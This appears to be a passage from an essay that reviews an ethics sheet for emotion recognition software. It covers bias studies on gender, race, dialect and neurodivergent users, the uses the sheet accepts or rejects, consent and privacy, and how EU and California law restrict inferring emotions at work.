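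More context usually helps a system recognize emotion, and some kinds intrude less on privacy than others (#27). "Fine" means something different after an hour of quarrelling than it does after "How was lunch?" The earlier messages in a conversation reveal much less than a file on the speaker's past moods, so a team could start with those messages and measure whether adding the file improves the results.

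He also wants systems to show which evidence led to a prediction (#36). An explanation should be faithful to what the model did and understandable to a reader, but these aims can conflict. "Flagged because of the word *hate*" is easy to follow, but it may be a poor account of how a model with billions of parameters reached its prediction. For charts of public mood, he recommends letting users click through to the underlying texts (#37). This takes little effort and helps catch embarrassing mistakes, such as reading widely quoted song lyrics as a rise in national sadness.

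Accuracy is only one factor in choosing a method (#24). Energy use is another, and Mohammad asks researchers to report how much computation each example takes and how accuracy changes with the computing budget (#31). A small model that is nearly as accurate as a large one may be the better choice.

### Do systems treat social groups alike?

Mohammad distinguishes two kinds of group bias (#33). A system may misread texts that *mention* a group, or texts that members of the group *write*. Much of the early evidence on emotion software concerns the first kind, which is easier to test.

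Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, built 8,640 short sentences from eleven templates. They compared pairs that differed only in the person mentioned, such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". For race, they compared average scores for sentences with names common among African Americans and among European Americans. Fifty teams in an earlier competition ran their systems on the sentences without knowing what they were for, producing 219 sets of scores between 0 and 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence.

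About 75% of the submissions for the four emotions, and 86% of those for valence, consistently scored one gender higher. Racial differences were even more common. Most submissions gave the African American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and the European American names higher scores for joy and valence. The average differences were small, at 0.03 or less, although one pair of sentences differed by 0.34. A difference of 0.03 rarely matters for one message, but it could matter to a company that ranks thousands of complaints by anger and answers only the top few.

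Systems that performed well were not necessarily fair. Most submissions that showed no significant gender difference did poorly on ordinary tweets. The researchers' simple baseline, which learned only from the competition's training tweets, also showed small differences, so some of the bias came from that data.

The study predates modern language models. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on six newer models. They took 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs, swapped the gender and asked each model to choose from 26 emotions. Only 4 of the 155 comparisons they could make were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly eight expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and none of the four involved GPT-5-mini. The result is encouraging, but the test compared total counts, so it would miss a model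 that labelled women angrier in some scenes and men angrier in equally many others.

Stereotypes are easier to find when researchers ask a model to adopt an identity. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) reports that models assigned a nationality and gender linked anger and shame with men, and sadness and fear with women. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025), Llama mislabeled 26.5% of all emotions as frustration when it answered as a physically disabled person. The study also found that a combined bias weakened for Black women with high incomes. This supports Mohammad's point about intersectionality (#48), since separate averages for race and for gender would hide such a pattern. But these studies test what a model associates with a label such as "disabled", and its errors on disabled people's own writing might be quite different.

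### When the group writes the text

In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested the second kind of bias. They studied African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar. For example, "I be out every Friday" describes a habit. From 2.7 million tweets posted in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014, they selected 875, about half of them with many features of the dialect. Only African American annotators fluent in AAVE determined the labels for those. This applies Mohammad's advice on diverse annotators and fits Li and colleagues' finding that annotators who resemble an author match the author's own labels slightly better.

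Among tweets in which the annotators found no anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, wrongly flagged anger in 60% of the dialect-heavy ones and 25% of the others. GPT-4o-mini made far fewer such errors, but it was still 2.8 times as likely to make them on the dialect-heavy tweets as on the others, and four times as likely to miss joy. The models' labels depended more on profanity than the fluent annotators' labels did. A model that treats swearing as hostility will mislabel posts from a community in which friends swear at each other for fun.

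The exact figures deserve some caution. Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo gave it a score of at least 0.05, a very low threshold that probably inflates both of the model's rates. Only three fluent annotators took part, and just one or two of them labeled each dialect-heavy tweet, while the other tweets averaged more than three annotators. If a tweet's only annotator missed anger, a correct prediction of anger would count as false. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the fluent annotators generally marked more emotion than the others, and four models with different designs all erred in the same direction.

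The researchers also found that models predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (a correlation of 0.27). This is weaker evidence of bias, since nobody labelled most of those tweets and moods may really differ between neighbourhoods. But it shows how measuring large-scale trends, which Mohammad considers safer, could go wrong. A city that mapped public anger with such a model might send police to a neighbourhood, or withhold investment from it, because the model mistook its residents' dialect for anger.

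Training on more varied text helped only a little. Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini trained further on community publications and oral histories, reduced the ratio for anger from 2.8 to 2.6.

### Neurodivergent people

Most emotion software is built on the assumption that its users express feelings in typical ways. Mohammad names autistic people and people with alexithymia as groups it neglects (#7). He asks builders to at least acknowledge this and report results for these groups separately. The disability movement's slogan "nothing about us without us", which he quotes in #8, also applies here.

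*I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) reviews examples of the harm, such as voice analysis that may classify autistic people's speech as "monotonous" and hiring software that may treat a lack of eye contact as a lack of confidence. In both cases the software measures something real, such as a flat tone, but interprets it by a rule that holds for other people.

Such failures barely change a system's overall accuracy. If 2% of users are autistic, and a system is right about 50% of them and 80% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is 79.4%. Reporting results separately for autistic people would expose the problem, but a random test of 1,000 people would include only about 20 of them, and the margin of error on their result would be about 22 percentage points either way. The sheet's request to report results separately is therefore of little use unless builders deliberately recruit more autistic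 participants.

### Measuring groups without harming them

Mohammad asks for separate results by group (#47) but sees risks in every way of finding out who belongs to which group (#50). Asking people requires meaningful consent, and even when they describe themselves in their own words, researchers may later merge their answers into cruder categories. Guessing from names or writing style can misgender people, and the same technique could help anyone single out a minority. Readers may also take published results as proof of innate differences (#49). For example, they might read Dorn and colleagues' neighbourhood finding as evidence that Black residents are angrier, although the tests on labelled tweets suggest that the models are wrong.

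Not measuring errors is worse, because they continue and nobody can prove them. Proof also matters for discrimination as a question of rights, since a person contesting a prediction has a stronger case if she can show that the system often fails people like her.

Mohammad's most useful suggestion is to divide the data by something other than a social category, such as skin tone instead of race when testing face recognition. Dorn and colleagues did this by scoring the dialect of each tweet, so they didn't need to ask or guess any author's race. Dialect is also closer to the cause of any difference in performance, since a text model responds to wording. However, the dialect score correlated at 0.68 with the share of African American residents in the author's neighbourhood, so a malicious user could still use it to roughly infer race. The score also misses Black writers who don't use the dialect.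 Testing with invented sentences, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad did, requires no personal data, but it can't show how well a system works on what real people write.

The conflict is less severe than the sheet makes it appear, because a company only needs to know which groups its test participants belong to. It could pay a few hundred volunteers to describe themselves, write texts and label their own emotions, and let them withdraw later. This would be slower and more expensive than scraping tweets, and people who distrust the technology might decline to take part. But the company could check whether its system makes more errors for some groups than others without building a database of its customers' race, gender and diagnoses.

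## Where does the sheet accept emotion recognition, and where does it reject it?

Some uses of emotion recognition are objectionable even when the software is right, so a system that makes equally few errors for every social group could still do harm. Mohammad lists five uses he considers inappropriate (#9): judging from faces at an airport whether someone is dangerous, finding a government's opponents to persecute them, running lie detection on large numbers of people without judicial approval, raising people's insurance premiums because their posts suggest a mental health condition, and advertising to people when they are emotionally vulnerable.

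Mohammad is less definite about some other uses. He calls inferring someone's personality or suitability for a job "especially fraught", and using AER in the military, intelligence and education "especially controversial". He is more favourable to using it to help clinicians, study language and literature, and follow public health trends, though he says that listing an application does not mean endorsing it.

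### Would better software change the verdict?

The case against airport screening depends largely on accuracy. Suppose 10 of 10 million passengers are dangerous, and the software flags 9 of them and only 1% of everyone else. Security staff would question about 100,000 innocent people to find those 9. Real software would do worse because faces are weak evidence of feelings. A passenger who looks frightened may also just be afraid of flying.

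In the insurance case, by contrast, Mohammad objects to the higher premium whether the system inferred the condition "accurately or inaccurately", so a perfect system would not satisfy him. People don't choose to have depression, which weakens an insurer's possible reply that it already charges smokers more and that accurate prices are fair to everyone else. Customers who knew about the practice would also have a reason to stop telling their friends that they were ill. Accuracy makes matters worse for dissidents, since a government with a perfect detector could persecute more of them.

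Mohammad wants builders to ask first who benefits and whether the work will shift power from people who have a lot of it to people who have less (#6). These verdicts follow from that question, since the insurer and the government both gain power over people who get nothing in return. The question works well for extreme cases like these but is harder to apply to, say, a writing assistant that warns people when an email sounds angry. It may help a nervous junior employee and also help her manager phrase a dismissal.

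Mohammad's judgment of a use can also depend on legal procedure, as it does with lie detection. He rejects lie detection "en masse without proper warrants or judicial approval", and calls it controversial even in carefully restricted individual cases. A court order would therefore make it less objectionable to him, although it would not make the software more accurate.

### When does managing emotions become manipulation?

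Advertising to vulnerable people is the hardest of the five to separate from uses Mohammad accepts. He thinks any chatbot has to manage its users' emotions to some extent, because it needs to notice when someone is upset to avoid making things worse (#30). A company could use the same ability to detect when a customer is sad, and he notes that people buy more when they are sad. A political campaign could use it to choose when to suggest whom to vote for or dislike. But he says people may take a more positive view of systems that help someone stop smoking or persuade the public to follow health advice in a pandemic.

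Mohammad leaves the boundary to context and "meaningful consent". Consent is a better test than good intentions, since most governments that nudge their citizens believe they are doing them good. A smoker who installs an app that messages her when she seems low has asked for those messages, unlike a shopper whose store waits until he is miserable to sell him something. By this test, the pandemic messages are more doubtful than Mohammad suggests, because few people agree in advance to let a health ministry adapt its messages to their moods.

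### Hiring, schools and the military

Mohammad discusses hiring in more detail than any other contested use. A company that infers personality from emotional patterns needs a sound measure of personality, and he notes that psychologists criticise the popular Myers-Briggs test because people often get a different result when they retake it. The Big Five traits have greater validity, but he warns that it is easy to overstate conclusions from them too. Even if better software measured personality accurately, that would not justify using it for hiring, because he finds little or no evidence that choosing employees or teams by personality does any good.

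Mohammad gives no separate reasons for calling education controversial. His treatment of governments is also uneven. He marks it as controversial for military and intelligence agencies to track how populations feel about a government, but gives no such warning about policy-makers tracking public support for and opposition to their policies. The same software could do both jobs on the same posts. The two uses differ in who receives the results and whether the recipients can trace an opinion to a person, and Mohammad might have said more about both in a sheet for people who build these systems.

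### The uses he favours

In medicine, Mohammad accepts AER in "high-stakes applications" if it assists human experts (#34). He still asks whether anyone should use automatic systems where nobody can quantify the harm of an error, and what should happen when a system detects a high risk of suicide. An alarm from a mood diary at night is not much use unless someone is on duty to respond, and a false alarm could bring an unwanted visit from the police. He also raises confidentiality, pointing to a 2021 research competition on predicting suicide risk whose organisers kept the data in a secure enclave.

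Research on literature carries fewer risks, because misreading a fictional character's emotions can't harm the character. Mohammad worries here about living artists and audiences, including who gets credit for art made with AI and how years of automated recommendations affect the variety of work people see. The risks of studying public-health trends fall somewhere in between. These studies rarely lead to a decision about a particular person, but they use texts from real people who may not know that anyone is studying them.

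### Humans must decide, and people must be able to object

Mohammad's rule against fully automated decisions allows AER to assist the people who decide, but he warns that AER may also bias them. This is a serious problem for the rule, because a company could say that a human decided even when the scores largely determined the outcome. For example, a recruiter with 400 applications scored for "enthusiasm" may never open the lowest-scoring ones.

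The rule also fits poorly with Mohammad's support for emotionally aware chatbots. A chatbot that softens its tone because a user seems upset has made an automated decision based on an inferred emotion, and nobody can review each reply before the user sees it. He presumably means the rule to cover only decisions with serious consequences, but he doesn't say which decisions count as serious.

People can only object to a prediction they know about, so Mohammad wants builders to tell everyone concerned which decisions they have automated, in whole or in part (#10). He also recommends that artificial agents say they are artificial at the start of a conversation, though he acknowledges studies that found negative effects of doing so.

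Mohammad also calls for contestability (#40), citing an argument by Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019) that ways of challenging a prediction matter more than explanations of it. The tools he suggests would let people change an input and see what happens, find the most similar case that received a different label, or check the system's confidence and its accuracy for different groups. These tools would help someone understand a system, but they are a weak means of redress. A job applicant whom a video system scored as "unenthusiastic" might learn that smiling more would have raised her score. That would teach her to perform for the software, but it wouldn't get her the interview. To get it, she would need someone with the authority to overturn the result, and the sheet's list of tools doesn't include this.

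The remaining safeguards concern harm that builders did not intend. Mohammad asks builders to set aside time and money to work out how people could misuse a system (#38), and to give users a way to report problems even when the system works "correctly" (#39). Reporting only helps with harms that users notice, and a customer who pays more because an advertiser targeted her at a bad moment will probably never know there was anything to report.

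### Privacy as a choice

Mohammad cites the privacy expert Ann Cavoukian's view that privacy is about choice, not secrecy: "You have to be the one to make the decision" (#42). He uses it to answer the common defense of surveillance that those with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. Someone may be happy for her friends to know she is grieving and still object when her bank infers it. He calls the continuous collection of emotion data without meaningful consent harmful to the individual and "dangerous to society". He also wants more thorough consent for more sensitive data, and asks researchers to get permission again before reusing or sharing it.

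Consent only protects people who can refuse. Mohammad says that users of online platforms often have no meaningful choice about privacy (#44). An employee whose manager asks her to agree to emotion monitoring has even less choice, since refusing may look like admitting low morale. Mohammad could rightly answer that such consent is not meaningful, but the sheet doesn't include guidance to help an employer recognise when consent is meaningful.

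Individual choice also fails to protect groups (#43). Mohammad quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi: "There are very few Moby-Dicks. Most of us are sardines." The fisherman wants the whole shoal, not any one sardine, so the shoal is what needs protection. Suppose a company pools the messages from each of its warehouses, removes the names and finds that the night shift at one site is unusually angry. If it then moves that shift's work elsewhere, everyone on the shift loses their job, including people who wrote nothing angry, even though the company never identified anyone.

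Mohammad advises preferring anonymous data and group-level results, but this argument limits that advice, because more reliable results about a group are also more useful to someone who wants to act against it.

### Policing and protest

Mohammad warns that authoritarian governments may use emotion recognition to curtail free expression and the right to protest, citing *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a report on China's emotion recognition market by ARTICLE 19, an organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression. Even inaccurate software can do this harm. People who believe that a camera can detect hostility to the government will control their expressions and stay away from demonstrations, and a police officer who wants a reason to detain someone may not care whether the reading was correct.

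He also cites the report on self-incrimination (#45). Many countries give accused people a right not to testify against themselves, and police could use emotion or deception detection to get around it. If a suspect refuses to answer a question about a burglary, the police may offer the software's reading of her face as the answer. Whether the right protects her depends on whether the reading counts as testimony. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the US Supreme Court allowed police to take a blood sample without consent because blood is physical evidence, but it suggested that lie detector tests might be different because they can draw out what is essentially testimony. Emotion recognition seems closer to a lie detector test, since the police would want it for what it supposedly reveals about the suspect's mind. If the reading is wrong, she is worse off still, because she has to rebut a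 statement she never made.

### Should anyone build these systems?

Mohammad judges emotion recognition case by case, which puts him between people who would stop the work altogether and those who want to use it more widely. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers whether it is "inherently unethical" to develop machine learning systems that predict people's internal psychological characteristics, such as emotions, gender identity and sexual orientation. Of those who took a side, 48% agreed at least weakly.

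Many respondents complained about the question. Some objected to grouping a passing state such as emotion with lasting traits such as sexual orientation. Others said their answer depended on what data the model used or whether the law protected the trait. Some thought such systems were not inherently unethical but were acceptable only in a tiny number of carefully considered cases. Their view is probably close to Mohammad's, although they would have counted as disagreeing.

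The survey also can't show which side had the majority. Its 327 respondents had each published at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years. They made up about 5% of those eligible, and 58% of them were in the United States. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The survey does show that opposition to the whole enterprise was common among the people who could have built it. Only 25% agreed that better data and more accurate models could in principle solve the main ethical problems of machine learning, which supports Mohammad's view that a system can do harm while working as designed.

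The best argument for a complete ban is that a tool built for one purpose is easy to use for another. Mohammad accepts that emotion recognition, like any enabling technology, is open to misuse. A researcher who releases a model for studying gratitude can't stop a government ministry from using it on critics. Defenders of wider use can reply that a ban on development would also stop mood diaries for patients and tools that detect tired drivers.

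I think the argument for banning the *development* of text emotion recognition has weakened since 2022, because general-purpose language models can now label emotions without anyone building a special system.

A ban on particular *uses* can still work because it applies to an employer or insurer whichever model they choose. Recent laws take this approach.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions since 2 February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban applies even when people consent, which protects employees who are afraid to refuse. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines extend "workplace" to recruitment and interpret the exceptions narrowly, so an employer can't justify monitoring everyone's stress levels by calling it a safety measure.

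However, the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from *biometric* data. Under the guidelines, this includes a person's face, voice and typing rhythm, but not the content of what she writes. The ban therefore does not cover written text, the main subject of Mohammad's sheet. An employer may not infer from an employee's typing rhythm that she is angry, but the ban does not stop it from inferring this from what she writes. Data protection law still applies to both.

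It also leaves out customers. According to the guidelines, a call centre may use voice analysis to detect a caller's anger, but not the employee's. Since both voices are on the same call, the company has to make sure its software analyses only the caller's.

### What California's law adds

California's Assembly Bill 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, comes closer to covering text. The final version, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), sets no start date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California bills signed this year. It forbids employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", or to collect data from their nervous systems. Under the law, surveillance tools include any system that collects employees' "communications" other than through direct human observation.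 On a plain reading, this covers software that scans staff emails or chat messages for frustration, though no court has yet interpreted the law.

The law also leaves out job applicants, pupils and customers, because it protects only employees. It exempts some aircraft and defence work where federal rules or contracts make the surveillance reasonably necessary. The penalty is at most $500 per violation, which a large company might hardly notice unless each employee or each scan counts as a separate violation.

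An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier, broader draft that would also have banned inferences from the way people walk and inferences about workers' "protected activity", which in labour law includes organising a union. The ban on inferences about protected activity would have been the closest provision in either law to Mohammad's rule against finding dissidents. Rosanes (2026), in *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace*, reports that employers feared earlier drafts would cover ordinary security cameras and systems that detect distracted or tired drivers.

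The final law does not prohibit surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise" if they do not do the forbidden things. Rosanes takes this wording to mean that safety tools are legal as long as they don't infer emotions. An employer could argue that "to ensure safety" creates a separate exception, which would let it look for angry employees in the name of preventing violence.

A companion law, Senate Bill 947, stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, as Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) explains. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. This improves on Mohammad's rule because a manager cannot meet the requirement merely by approving the software's score.

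### Stricter and looser than the law

| Use | Ethics sheet | EU emotion ban | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer scans staff emails for anger | No specific verdict; consent and human decisions needed | Outside the ban | Banned, on a plain reading |
| Employer reads emotions from staff faces or voices | Same as for emails | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions | Banned; scope of safety clause unclear |
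| Recruiter scores applicants' emotions on video | Especially fraught | Banned | Outside the law |
| School monitors pupils' faces | Controversial | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions | Outside the law |
| Call centre detects customers' anger by voice | No specific verdict; consent and disclosure needed | Outside the ban | Probably outside the law |
| Insurer raises premiums after reading posts | Inappropriate | Outside the ban | Outside the law |

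The sheet is stricter than these laws mainly because its rules on consent, disclosure and human decisions apply to customers, passengers and policyholders as well as employees, and to words as well as faces. It is looser at work and in schools, where Mohammad asks for care and the EU forbids most biometric emotion recognition. His approach allows good uses that lawmakers did not foresee, but it also lets an employer decide whether its employees' consent was meaningful.

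His advice to claim only perceived emotion could help a company avoid AB 1883. A vendor whose product finds "messages most readers would consider angry" could argue that it makes no inference about anyone's emotional state, though the employee whose messages it flagged would be no better off. A court could reject this argument by looking at how the employer uses the flags, because a manager who calls in the "angry" employees for a talk has inferred how they feel.
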